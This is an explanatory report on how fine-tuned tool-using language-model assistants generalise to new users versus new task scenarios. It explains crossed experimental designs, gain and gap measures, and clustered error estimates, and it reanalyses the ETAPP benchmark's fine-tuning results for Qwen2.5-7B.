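# How fine-tuned language-model behaviour transfers to new user preferences and to new scenarios

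## What does it mean for fine-tuned behaviour to carry over to a new user or a new scenario?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model which outside programs to call, in what order and with what inputs. The examples come from a limited number of people and tasks, so once the model is in use, it has to handle preferences and tasks that the examples did not cover. Researchers call it transfer, or generalisation, when the trained behaviour still works in such cases. This report covers transfer to new users and to new scenarios. A scenario is the task a user sets, together with the tools and steps it needs.

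*Evaluating Personalized Tool-Augmented LLMs from the Perspectives of Personalization and Proactivity* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced ETAPP, a benchmark for assistants that use tools on behalf of a particular person. The paper's fine-tuning experiment suggests that fine-tuned behaviour transfers more easily to new user preferences than to new scenarios. What this means depends on what fine-tuning changes in a model and what it leaves to the prompt.

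### What fine-tuning does

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each a prompt and an answer that someone has approved, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the approved answers more probable. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

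$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log P_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Each token of an approved answer adds a penalty that depends on the probability the model assigned to it, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The penalty falls from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

This sum does not include the reason an answer was right. Suppose one training answer recommends blueberries to a user whose profile mentions a low-sugar diet. The loss on that example falls whether the model learns to link blueberries with the diet or with the word "fruit". Only further examples, with other users who want other fruit, can distinguish between these two links.

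Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use a cheaper form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, as it is and adds a correction, so that the layer computes with

$$W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has size $d \times r$, $A$ has size $r \times k$, the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training touches only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that means about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training with exactly its old behaviour. The loss is normally the same cross-entropy as before, as *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) notes in its account of the method.

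### How a model uses tools

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to read a calendar or order from a shop. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes the usual process. The developer sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs. The model replies with a call, for instance to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The developer's program runs the tool and sends the output back. The model then either answers the user or makes another call, and this repeats for as long as the task requires.

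*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test, as checking whether a model picks the right tool, formats the call correctly, fills in the right inputs and makes no call when no tool fits. A personal assistant can pass all of these checks and still serve its user badly, for example by making a valid call that buys food the user cannot eat.

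Experiments on fine-tuned assistants use two output formats. In function calling (FC), the model emits each call as a fixed structured output. In ReAct, the model writes a short thought before a call. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe this as an enlargement of the set of possible actions: to the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that affect the outside world they add the set $\mathcal{L}$ of pieces of language. A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It does join the context, so every later action can depend on it. (The border between the formats has blurred since, because current reasoning models generate reasoning before a structured call too, and OpenAI's guide tells developers to pass it back along with the tool's output.)

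Thoughts helped a little when a model saw only a few worked examples in its prompt. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with the same prompts without thoughts on PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Adding thoughts raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on multi-step questions about Wikipedia and from 58.9% to 60.9% on fact-checking. Fine-tuning made a larger difference. On the multi-step questions, two smaller versions of PaLM did worst with ReAct out of four methods when they were only prompted, but best with it after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so this result concerns how well a model learns a format and doesn't show whether that learning transfers. It is still a reason to distinguish FC from ReAct in later experiments. A thought such as "she avoids sugar, so berries" includes the reason for an action in the text the model is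 trained to produce, while a bare call omits it.

### The assistant as a policy

One line of notation covers all of this. Let $p_u$ be the profile of user $u$, the text in the prompt that states who the user is and what he or she prefers. Let $q$ be the request, and let $h_t$ be the steps so far, that is, all earlier actions and the tool outputs they produced. The assistant is then a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action $a_t$:

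$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid p_u, q, h_t)$$

*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training personalised agents by reinforcement learning, uses a similar form, with a state $s_t$ in place of $h_t$. SFT fits the policy to demonstrations by raising the probability of each demonstrated action given the profile, request and earlier steps in that demonstration.

After training, $\theta$ is fixed and only the text that the policy conditions on varies. The demonstrations covered certain profiles and requests. At test time the profile, the request, or both can be new, and transfer means that the policy still chooses good actions in these cases. The history $h_t$ is nearly always new in some respect, since even a familiar request from an unfamiliar user returns health records that no demonstration contained.

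In an invented example, an assistant has access to a health log, a workout log, a calendar and a shop. In one of its training demonstrations, a user named Anna, whose profile says she keeps to a low-sugar diet, writes "recommend some fruit". The assistant opens the health log, then the workout log, and finds that she ran ten kilometres that morning. It then searches the shop for fruit in stock and recommends strawberries and blueberries because they are low in sugar.

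Now Ben makes the same request. He appears nowhere in the training data, and his profile says that he wants to gain weight and is allergic to strawberries. The steps that worked for Anna also work for him. The model uses the same tools in the same order, then checks the shop's fruit against the diet. It has to work out the result of that check for Ben, and the text it needs is already in its context. If it has learned Anna's answer instead of her procedure, it will recommend strawberries despite his allergy.

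Suppose instead that Anna returns with a request that no demonstration covered: "order food for Saturday's picnic". Her diet, which the model has seen before, still applies, but the steps are different. The model has to check the calendar first, because Saturday's entry gives the number of guests, which sets the quantities, and the start time, which sets the latest delivery. The workout log is of no use. A model that has only learned the sequence "health log, workout log, shop" will follow it and order the wrong amount of food. The prompt states Ben's allergy in his profile, but it doesn't list the right steps for Anna's request, so the model has to derive them from the request and the tool descriptions.

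| What is new | What the model can reuse | What it must work out afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for fruit | The tools, their order, the habit of checking the shop's stock against the diet | Which fruit suits Ben, from his profile and records |
| Anna asks for a picnic order | Her diet, the format of a call, how to search the shop | Which tools matter, their order, what passes from one call to the next |
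| Ben asks for a picnic order | The format of a call, the general habit of looking things up before acting | The steps, and how Ben's preferences bear on them |

Together with the familiar case of Anna asking for fruit, these rows make up the four cells that a controlled experiment compares.

The example is simpler than real use because Ben's preferences changed only the last step, while preferences can change the whole plan. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a one-day trip to Tokyo, where one user would want a route through museums and another a route built around anime. If Ben's profile said that he wants to approve every purchase, the assistant would need an extra step that Anna's demonstrations never showed, so serving a new user would partly mean following a new procedure. How easy transfer to new users looks in an experiment will therefore depend on how much those users differ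 in what they want done, rather than in which item they want at the end.

### Where a preference can sit

"New preferences" also covers several situations, depending on where the information about the user is. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit preferences, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the assistant has to infer from behaviour or context. Anna's low-sugar diet is explicit, but it would be implicit if her profile did not mention sugar and her past orders showed berries every week and never grapes or mangoes. The assistant would then have to notice the pattern, and it could guess wrong, since she might just like berries. *PEToolLLM* (2025) builds a benchmark around this harder case, with preferences that show only in a user's interaction history.

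Xu and colleagues also distinguish preferences by content. Topical preferences concern what the user cares about, such as a diet. Behavioural preferences concern how the user communicates and reasons, such as a wish for short answers, and are often stable across tasks.

A preference can also be stored in the model's weights. A developer could train a separate pair of LoRA matrices on each user's data and load the right pair when that user logs in. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA with this kind of swapping in mind, though more for tasks than for people. By their estimate, a hundred adapted versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies. In the notation above, the profile is no longer to the right of the bar, and $\theta$ becomes $\theta_u$. Ben has no $\theta_u$ on his first day, so there is nothing to transfer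 until he has supplied data and someone has trained on it. Asking whether a fine-tuned model works for unseen users therefore makes sense mainly for preferences that reach the model as text, in a profile or a history.

Preferences can also end up in the weights by accident. If every fruit demonstration comes from Anna or from people who eat as she does, nothing in the SFT data distinguishes "recommend fruit" from "recommend berries".

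### How new a scenario can be

Papers that report results on "unseen tasks" may mean different things by the phrase. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes tool tasks in a way that helps to sort these meanings. It represents the solution to a task $x$ as a graph $G_x = (C_x, E_x)$, where $C_x$ is the set of calls the task requires and $E_x$ is the set of dependencies, in which the output of one call feeds the input of another. In the picnic example, the order depends on the calendar because the guest count determines the quantities.

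The mildest change is new wording. "What fruit should I get?" is worded differently from Anna's original request but has the same graph. A new goal with known tools, like the picnic, changes the graph but uses only tools familiar from training. New tools are a bigger change. If the developer connects a glucose monitor next month, the model must work out what it does and when to consult it from only the name, description and input schema in the prompt. A harder instance keeps the goal and the tools but adds calls and dependencies, such as choosing a week of fruit for a household of four, each with a different diet, for under 30 euros.

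These can occur together, and a request with a new tool in a long chain of dependent calls is a much harder test than a reworded request. The number of calls alone is a poor guide to difficulty. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* compares four categories of the Berkeley leaderboard, two of which require several calls, but $E_x$ is empty in all four, meaning no call depends on the result of another. A model could do well on all of them without passing a result from one tool to another, which is most of what the picnic requires.

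### Why the difference matters in practice

Developers fine-tune partly to save money. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists shorter prompts among the benefits, as well as the option to train a smaller, cheaper model to excel at one task. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* page says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Developers who train open-weight models on their own machines still face the question of how fine-tuned behaviour transfers.

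The demonstrations often take the most work, because someone has to write or check every step, and for ReAct every thought as well. Yao and colleagues found manual annotation difficult at scale, so they had the large model generate examples and trained on 3,000 that had correct final answers. This works for questions with a known answer, but less well for fruit recommendations, where the right answer depends on who is asking.

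A deployed assistant gets new users every day, and nobody can write demonstrations for each of them in advance. Suppose a developer can afford 500 demonstrations, enough to cover 50 users with 10 tasks each or 5 users with 100 tasks each. If training on a handful of user profiles is enough for the model to handle unfamiliar ones well, the second plan is better because it covers more tasks. If it isn't enough, the assistant will carry out those 100 tasks for every new user as though that user were one of the original five.

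## How can an experiment tell the two kinds of transfer apart?

An experiment can separate the two kinds of transfer with a crossed design, which varies users and scenarios independently. Researchers can then measure how much of the benefit of fine-tuning disappears when only the user is new, and how much disappears when only the scenario is new. If a test changes both at once, a poor score could come from either change. A developer needs both measurements to decide whether to collect demonstrations from more users or for more scenarios.

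### The four cells

The researcher sorts the users into a seen and an unseen group, does the same with the scenarios, and trains only on seen users with seen scenarios. With 16 users and 50 scenarios, for instance, she might hold back 4 users and 10 scenarios:

| | 40 seen scenarios | 10 unseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seen users | 480 cases: 384 for training, 96 for testing | 120 cases for testing |
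| 4 unseen users | 160 cases for testing | 40 cases for testing |

If the test for the top-left cell repeats the training demonstrations, a high score may only show that the model remembers the answers. The researcher therefore holds back some of the pairs for the test, a fifth in this example. Training includes Anna's fruit request and other users' picnic requests, but Anna's picnic request appears only in the test.

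Biologists have the same problem when they predict whether two molecules interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether the training set contains both proteins, one or neither. The "both" class consists of new pairings of familiar proteins, so it corresponds to Anna's picnic. The scheme has four classes when the two members of a pair are of different kinds, as *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* shows for small RNA molecules and diseases. Users and scenarios fit this four-class version.

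### Gains and gaps

The researcher scores every cell twice, before and after fine-tuning, on the same test cases. Let $i$ be 1 for seen users and 0 for unseen users, and let $j$ do the same for scenarios. The gain in a cell is

$$G_{ij} = S^{\text{after}}_{ij} - S^{\text{before}}_{ij}$$

The user gap compares seen with unseen users while the kind of scenario stays fixed. The scenario gap compares seen with unseen scenarios while the kind of user stays fixed:

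$$\text{user gap}_j = G_{1j} - G_{0j} \qquad\qquad \text{scenario gap}_i = G_{i1} - G_{i0}$$

Each gap comes in two versions, and they need not agree. The difference between them is the interaction:

$$I = (G_{11} - G_{01}) - (G_{10} - G_{00}) = G_{11} - G_{01} - G_{10} + G_{00}$$

All four gains appear in this formula, so an experiment with an empty cell cannot estimate $I$. Suppose the gain is 10 points when both user and scenario are new, 12 for seen users with unseen scenarios, and 20 for unseen users with seen scenarios. If the missing gain $G_{11}$, for seen users with seen scenarios, is 22, the interaction is zero, and having seen the user adds 2 points whether or not the scenario is new. If $G_{11}$ is 35, having seen the user still adds 2 points on unseen scenarios but adds 15 on seen ones. The model would then have learned a good deal about how particular people want particular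 tasks done, which would not help a new user. The three known gains are consistent with either value of $G_{11}$. In their ETAPP experiment, Hao and colleagues tested those three cells but not seen users with seen scenarios.

The two mixed cells are enough to show which kind of novelty causes the larger loss. In the example, $G_{01} - G_{10}$ is 8 points, which equals the scenario gap minus the user gap. This holds whether one measures both gaps from the cell where everything is new (10 minus 2) or from the cell where everything is familiar (10 minus 2 if $G_{11}$ is 22, 23 minus 15 if it is 35). Finding the size of each loss requires a third cell.

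### Why the starting score matters

The next figures are invented. A researcher tests one group of users on seen and unseen scenarios, with scores out of 100.

| Scenarios | Before | After | Gain | Gain as a share of the starting score | Gain as a share of the missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 60 | 80 | 20 | 33% | 50% |
| Unseen | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50% | 33% |

The final scores are 80 on the seen scenarios and 60 on the unseen ones, but the same 20 points separated the two sets before training. The gains are therefore equal, and the scenario gap is zero. The final scores alone would wrongly suggest that the training had transferred badly, because the unseen scenarios were harder from the start.

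Percentage gains would mislead in the other direction. A rise of 20 points is a third of a starting score of 60 but half of a starting score of 40, so the unseen scenarios, which started lower, appear to have benefited more. Dividing instead by the gap between the starting score and the maximum reverses the order again. Hao and colleagues print percentage gains next to their scores, so readers have to subtract the scores themselves to find the gain in points.

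Points aren't a perfect scale either. A model that starts at 90 cannot gain 20, and a step from 40 to 60 may take less learning than one from 60 to 80. It is best to choose seen and unseen scenarios on which the untrained model scores about the same, because the larger gain is then the same on all three measures. If that isn't possible, a gap that has the same sign on all three measures is more reliable than one that appears on only one.

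### Simpler designs

Many studies hold out one factor at a time. In *FingerTip 20K*, for example, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) removed three users, seven apps and four categories of intent from a set of phone recordings and tested on each group separately. This approach can measure one gap for new users and one for new scenarios if it includes a reference test on familiar cases and a score from before training for every group. Without the scores from before training, a drop may only mean that the held-out group was harder. Either way, the approach doesn't test new users in new scenarios, a combination that a deployed assistant will often face.

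*Tell Me What To Learn* (Bennett, Zollo and Zemel, 2026) used a nested design, in which each topic has its own preferences. It tested a memory system on ten topics that no training instruction had targeted. A preference about pets has no counterpart under travel, so this design can't test new topics with old preferences. Success shows that the behaviour survived both changes at once, but a failure could come from the new topic, the new preferences or both. The researcher can partly separate these causes by also testing new preferences under old topics. Any further drop in performance on new topics is then due to the change of topic, as long as the preferences are about equally unfamiliar in both tests.

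### What can distort the gaps

Near-duplicates in the training and test sets make transfer to new scenarios look better than it is. If the training data contain "recommend some fruit" and the test set counts "what fruit should I get?" as an unseen scenario, the gain on unseen scenarios rises and the scenario gap shrinks. This often happens when researchers split a pooled dataset case by case. *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification* describes how cases from the same document then end up on both sides of the split. The paper confirms that the two sides of its own split shared no source document, but notes that this doesn't rule out paraphrases. For an assistant, it is safer to group scenarios by the calls they need and the dependencies between those calls, and to assign each group entirely to one side. Profiles also need checking for near-duplicates. If the training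 data include a runner on a low-sugar diet and a held-out user is another, the user gap will be close to zero however little the model has learned about reading profiles.

All 50 of Hao and colleagues' instructions draw on one set of 33 tools, so a held-out instruction can still require tools that the model practised on during training. A gain on held-out instructions may therefore come from better use of familiar tools, and it is not evidence of how well the model would use new ones. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of new queries and new tools by crossing seen and unseen queries with seen and unseen tools.

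A harder problem is that the two kinds of novelty have no common unit of measurement. If the users differ only in which fruit they like while the scenarios differ in every step, a small user gap and a large scenario gap reflect the researcher's choices as much as the effects of fine-tuning. It would help to measure how much each change alters the correct behaviour. Yang and colleagues compared people's action sequences by Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many insertions, deletions and replacements are needed to turn one sequence into the other. For similar intents, sequences from users in different age groups resembled each other less than sequences from the same user. A researcher could compute this similarity for each kind of change, then compare the gaps only where the two changes are about equally large. I know of no simple way to do this for preferences that alter the content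 of an answer but not its steps.

If the LLM judge, the language model that scores the answers, marks everything half a point too high, the gain is unaffected because the half point cancels out. A judge that scores the style of fine-tuned answers too highly inflates the gains, and it also distorts the gaps if that style appears mainly on seen scenarios. Random errors average out, but more slowly than the number of cases suggests. Hao and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with human scores on a scale from 0 to 5. For proactivity, meaning useful help beyond the request, the average difference was 0.01, but the range that should hold 95% of the differences ran from -1.88 to 1.90. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.96 points per case. Over 100 cases with independent errors, the average would be off by about 0.1. But the judge uses key points that people wrote once for each instruction,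 so a badly worded key point affects the scores for every user who gives that instruction. If the 100 cases came from ten instructions, and all cases with the same instruction shared the same error, the average would be off by about 0.3.

### Why 16 users times 50 tasks are not 800 independent cases

The same reasoning applies to the model's own mistakes. If the model never learns to check the calendar before ordering for a picnic, it will fail the picnic request for all 16 users, and all 16 failures will reflect the same gap in what it learned. Likewise, if the model misreads a user's profile, it can get all 50 of that user's tasks wrong.

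A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests, shows how much this matters. If clusters contain $\bar{n}$ cases each and the correlation between cases in a cluster is $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by the design effect

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

With 16 users per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 8.5, so the 800 cases carry as much information as 94 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they carry as much as 50, the number of tasks.

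Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering on real tests. One of them, MGSM, has 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages, much like 50 tasks for 16 users. The usual standard error, which treats all 2,500 items as independent, was 0.86 percentage points, while the clustered standard error was 1.62. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the usual one.

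Miller's formula for comparing two models also suits a gain, since the model before and after training answers the same cases. Let $d_{k,c}$ be the gain on case $k$ in cluster $c$, $\bar{d}$ the average gain and $n$ the number of cases. Then

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_c \sum_k \sum_l (d_{k,c} - \bar{d})(d_{l,c} - \bar{d})\right)^{1/2}$$

where $k$ and $l$ both run over the cases in a cluster. If the gains in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, their products are positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products of different cases roughly cancel and the usual standard error returns.

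This version handles one kind of cluster, but users and scenarios cut across each other. The extension adds up the products for every two cases that share a user or a scenario:

$$V = V_{\text{user}} + V_{\text{scenario}} - V_{\text{case}}$$

The first two terms are the squared standard errors clustered by user and by scenario. Both include the product of each case with itself, so the last term subtracts one copy.

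The precision of the user gap depends mainly on the number of users, and the precision of the scenario gap on the number of scenarios. The user gap on unseen scenarios compares two groups of people on the same tasks, so differences between tasks largely cancel but differences between people remain. The scenario gap compares two groups of tasks for the same people, so differences between people largely cancel instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that gains vary with a standard deviation of 5 points between users and 15 points between scenarios. In the grid with 12 seen and 4 unseen users, the standard error of the user gap is at least $5\sqrt{1/12 + 1/4}$, or 2.9 points. With 40 seen and 10 unseen scenarios, the standard error of the scenario gap is at least $15\sqrt{1/40 + 1/10}$, or 5.3 points. The experiment could easily miss a true user gap of 5 points, so finding no significant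 user gap would be weak evidence that behaviour transfers well to new users. Running each case several times reduces the noise from the model's random sampling, but not the error from having few users.

Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum at about 50 and reports that, with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Sixteen users fall in that range. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a borderline interaction, tested with 20 clusters, that had a p-value of 0.050 under the standard test and 0.062 under a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the result varies.

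A bootstrap for crossed data has to redraw users and scenarios separately. Owen's method, from *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), does this and keeps every case that pairs a drawn user with a drawn scenario. If the user Anna is drawn twice and the picnic scenario three times, Anna's picnic case enters the new dataset six times. The variance estimated this way is approximate. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed data.

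Another option is a statistical model with a separate term for each user and each scenario. With only one observation per combination, this model can't distinguish an effect specific to that combination from noise, as *DEPART* (2026) points out for a similar grid of models, benchmarks and languages. If the assistant handles Anna's picnic badly once, only further runs can show whether it has a particular problem with Anna's picnics.

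These methods all deal with the choice of test cases. They treat the fine-tuned model as fixed, but another training run or a different set of held-out users could have produced different gaps. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* addressed this by training and testing each model ten times, splitting the data differently each time, and reporting the spread of the results. Ten runs are feasible for a small model fine-tuned with LoRA on a few hundred demonstrations.

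## What happened when a model was fine-tuned on 200 personal-assistant tasks?

When Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 200 tasks from their ETAPP benchmark, nearly all of its scores rose, including those for users and scenarios absent from the training data. They rose most when the user was new but the scenario was familiar. The researchers concluded that a model can reuse a learned series of tool calls for people with different preferences, but struggles to work out what to do in a new scenario. The results support this conclusion well for one of ETAPP's three scores, but for the other two, the advantage of a familiar scenario is smaller and depends on the output format.

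### What the benchmark contains

Hao and colleagues published ETAPP at the ACL conference in July 2025. It pairs each of 16 invented users with each of 50 scenarios ("instructions" in the paper), giving 800 test cases. A language model wrote the users' profiles, starting from a range of professions, and people checked them. One user is James Harrington, a 45-year-old chief executive in San Francisco who follows a Mediterranean diet, listens to jazz and flies first class.

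Most preferences in ETAPP are explicit, because each user's preferences are written out in two layers. A general profile covers the person's life as a whole, and eight more detailed texts cover particular kinds of tools, such as music or shopping. The model receives a detailed text only when the matching tools are involved. In a test with GPT-4o, this shortened the average input from 3,444 to 2,393 tokens and left the scores about the same.

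The assistant has 33 working functions in nine categories: health monitoring, calendar, weather, shopping, email, web browsing, music, travel and smart-home devices. Two more functions search for tools. The functions draw on a nine-day history for each user, with appointments, hourly health readings, workouts and emails. They return fixed data, much of it taken from real services, so a change in the weather or a broken connection can't affect a score.

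Three scores, each from 0 to 5, measure the result:

- Procedure measures whether the final response is complete and accurate. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the model followed a particular series of steps.
- Personalisation measures whether the response takes account of the user's preferences and current situation.
- Proactivity measures whether the model took useful steps beyond the request.

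For each scenario, people wrote a list of key points that a good response should satisfy, on average about three for personalisation and three for proactivity. One scenario is a request for fruit and vegetables, much like Anna's. A key point for personalisation is to consider the user's diet when searching the shop. The key points for proactivity are mostly to check two records the user never mentioned, their recent workouts and health, before that search.

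### How well the judge agreed with people

The judge, GPT-4o, marks each key point as missed, partly satisfied or satisfied, and then gives the three overall scores. Hao and colleagues compared its scores with human scores on 96 outputs, once with the key points and once without. The table shows the average human score minus the judge's score, followed by the range that should contain 95% of the differences.

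| Score | With key points | Without key points |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 0.43 (-1.55 to 2.40) | 0.09 (-1.93 to 2.12) |
| Personalisation | 0.17 (-2.11 to 2.44) | -0.49 (-2.94 to 1.96) |
| Proactivity | 0.01 (-1.88 to 1.90) | -1.54 (-3.79 to 0.70) |

The key points matter most for proactivity. Without them, GPT-4o scored proactivity about a point and a half higher than people did. Adding them almost eliminated the average difference and raised the share of outputs on which GPT-4o came within one point of the human score from about half to 89.6%.

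With key points, however, the judge agreed less with people on procedure, scoring it 0.43 points lower than they did. Hao and colleagues suspect that this happens because GPT-4o gives all three scores together, so weak personalisation and proactivity lower the procedure score. If they are right, a model that becomes more proactive should also get a higher procedure score, even if its responses are no more complete.

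All 96 outputs came from GPT-4o itself, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately GPT-4o judges a much smaller model's outputs, or whether it favours the style that such a model learns in fine-tuning.

### The training

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. Hao and colleagues made the demonstrations by having a language model write an answer for each task, which people then checked and labelled. They describe the training set as 200 instructions. Since ETAPP has only 50 different instructions, the 200 must be pairings of a user with a scenario, a quarter of the benchmark.

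They then split each demonstration into turns, which produced 841 training examples, about four per task. For a request like Anna's, one example would teach the model to open the health log first. The next would include the health log's output in the prompt and teach the model to open the workout log.

The training used LoRA with a rank of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 16, so the correction to each adapted weight matrix was $2BA$. The learning rate was 0.0001 and the batch size was 32. Three passes through the data took only about 80 weight updates.

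Hao and colleagues tried three formats. One was ReAct, with a worked example in the prompt. The other two used function calling, with training data that contained either written reasoning before each structured call or only the calls. Their results label the version with reasoning "FC", which is easy to mistake for the version with only the calls.

### The scores before and after

The next table gives the published scores before and after fine-tuning, with the gain in points in brackets.

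| Format | Users | Scenarios | Procedure | Personalisation | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Unseen | Seen | 3.29 → 4.09 (+0.80) | 3.28 → 3.75 (+0.47) | 1.57 → 2.79 (+1.22) |
| ReAct | Seen | Unseen | 2.76 → 3.47 (+0.71) | 2.97 → 3.28 (+0.31) | 1.35 → 1.99 (+0.64) |
| ReAct | Unseen | Unseen | 2.91 → 3.52 (+0.61) | 3.08 → 3.43 (+0.35) | 1.43 → 2.06 (+0.63) |
| FC with reasoning | Unseen | Seen | 3.33 → 3.81 (+0.48) | 2.65 → 3.49 (+0.84) | 1.07 → 2.37 (+1.30) |
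| FC with reasoning | Seen | Unseen | 3.08 → 3.23 (+0.15) | 2.66 → 3.00 (+0.34) | 1.07 → 1.72 (+0.65) |
| FC with reasoning | Unseen | Unseen | 3.03 → 3.29 (+0.26) | 2.64 → 3.14 (+0.50) | 1.07 → 1.73 (+0.66) |
| FC without reasoning | Unseen | Seen | 3.33 → 3.48 (+0.15) | 2.65 → 3.24 (+0.59) | 1.07 → 2.19 (+1.12) |
| FC without reasoning | Seen | Unseen | 3.08 → 2.67 (-0.41) | 2.66 → 2.68 (+0.02) | 1.07 → 1.62 (+0.55) |
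| FC without reasoning | Unseen | Unseen | 3.03 → 2.73 (-0.30) | 2.64 → 2.77 (+0.13) | 1.07 → 1.64 (+0.57) |

The fine-tuned model did well for its size. With ReAct, its proactivity score was 2.06 even when both user and scenario were new. The highest proactivity score in Hao and colleagues' main comparison of larger models was 1.87, from OpenAI's o1-preview. The two models answered different sets of cases, so these scores don't prove that the smaller one was better. But training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.43 to about the level of the best model in that comparison, so its effect on new scenarios is hard to call "limited", as the paper's introduction does.

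### How much a new scenario costs

These three cells give the scenario gap for unseen users and the user gap on unseen scenarios. A positive gap means training helped more in the familiar case.

| Format | Score | Scenario gap (unseen users) | User gap (unseen scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Procedure | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ReAct | Personalisation | 0.12 | -0.04 |
| ReAct | Proactivity | 0.59 | 0.01 |
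| FC with reasoning | Procedure | 0.22 | -0.11 |
| FC with reasoning | Personalisation | 0.34 | -0.16 |
| FC with reasoning | Proactivity | 0.64 | -0.01 |
| FC without reasoning | Procedure | 0.45 | -0.11 |
| FC without reasoning | Personalisation | 0.46 | -0.11 |
| FC without reasoning | Proactivity | 0.55 | -0.02 |

All nine scenario gaps are positive, while seven of the nine user gaps are slightly negative. This pattern fits the researchers' conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because all nine come from the same users, scenarios and judge.

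Proactivity is the clearest case. With function calling, the untrained model scored 1.07 in all three cells, so differences in initial difficulty can't explain the gaps after training. After training with reasoning, the model scored 2.37 on seen scenarios and 1.73 on unseen ones for the same unseen users. It scored 1.72 for seen users on unseen scenarios, so training on a user's other tasks made almost no difference.

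The result for procedure under ReAct is much less clear. With unseen users, the trained model scored 4.09 on seen scenarios and 3.52 on unseen ones, a gap of 0.57 points. The untrained model already had a gap of 0.38, so training added only 0.19. About three quarters of the gain in procedure remained when the scenario was new.

In one comparison, the percentages Hao and colleagues report give the opposite order from the gains in points. Under ReAct, procedure rose by 25.8% (0.71 points) for seen users on unseen scenarios and by 24.3% (0.80 points) for unseen users on seen scenarios. The percentage is higher for the unseen scenarios because they started from a lower score. A difference of 0.09 points is too small to support a general claim about procedure.

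Procedure may have transferred so well under ReAct because part of the gain came from learning the format. A ReAct call is ordinary text that a program has to parse. Hao and colleagues print an example of an error by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which wrote much of its plan into the field for a call's inputs. Mistakes like this can spoil a response to any request, so a model that stops making them improves on new scenarios as well as old ones. The scores are consistent with this explanation. In every cell, Qwen did worse on procedure with ReAct than with function calling before training, and better after training.

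The judge may also have widened the procedure gap. Hao and colleagues suspect that differences in proactivity carry over into its procedure scores. For unseen users under ReAct, proactivity rose by 0.59 points more on seen scenarios than on unseen ones. If a third of that difference carried over, it would account for the whole procedure gap of 0.19.

### Training without written reasoning

Hao and colleagues ran the fine-tuning experiment mainly to test whether reasoning matters when a model learns to use tools. The most direct test was the version trained on function calls without reasoning. In unseen scenarios, this version gave less complete responses than the model before fine-tuning. Its procedure score was 0.41 points lower for seen users and 0.30 points lower for unseen users.

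After training, the function-calling version with reasoning scored higher on procedure than the one without it, by 0.56 points on unseen scenarios for both groups of users and by 0.33 on seen scenarios. The gain in proactivity was much smaller, about 0.1 points on unseen scenarios and 0.18 on seen ones.

Hao and colleagues say that the improvement without reasoning was not significant, though they aren't reporting a statistical test. This fits the results for procedure but not for proactivity, where training on bare calls produced about 85% of the gain from reasoning in every cell. Plausibly, the model learned from the bare calls to look up more records before acting and carried this habit over to new scenarios, but did a worse job of combining the results into a complete answer. For the picnic, such a model might open the calendar and still order for the wrong number of guests.

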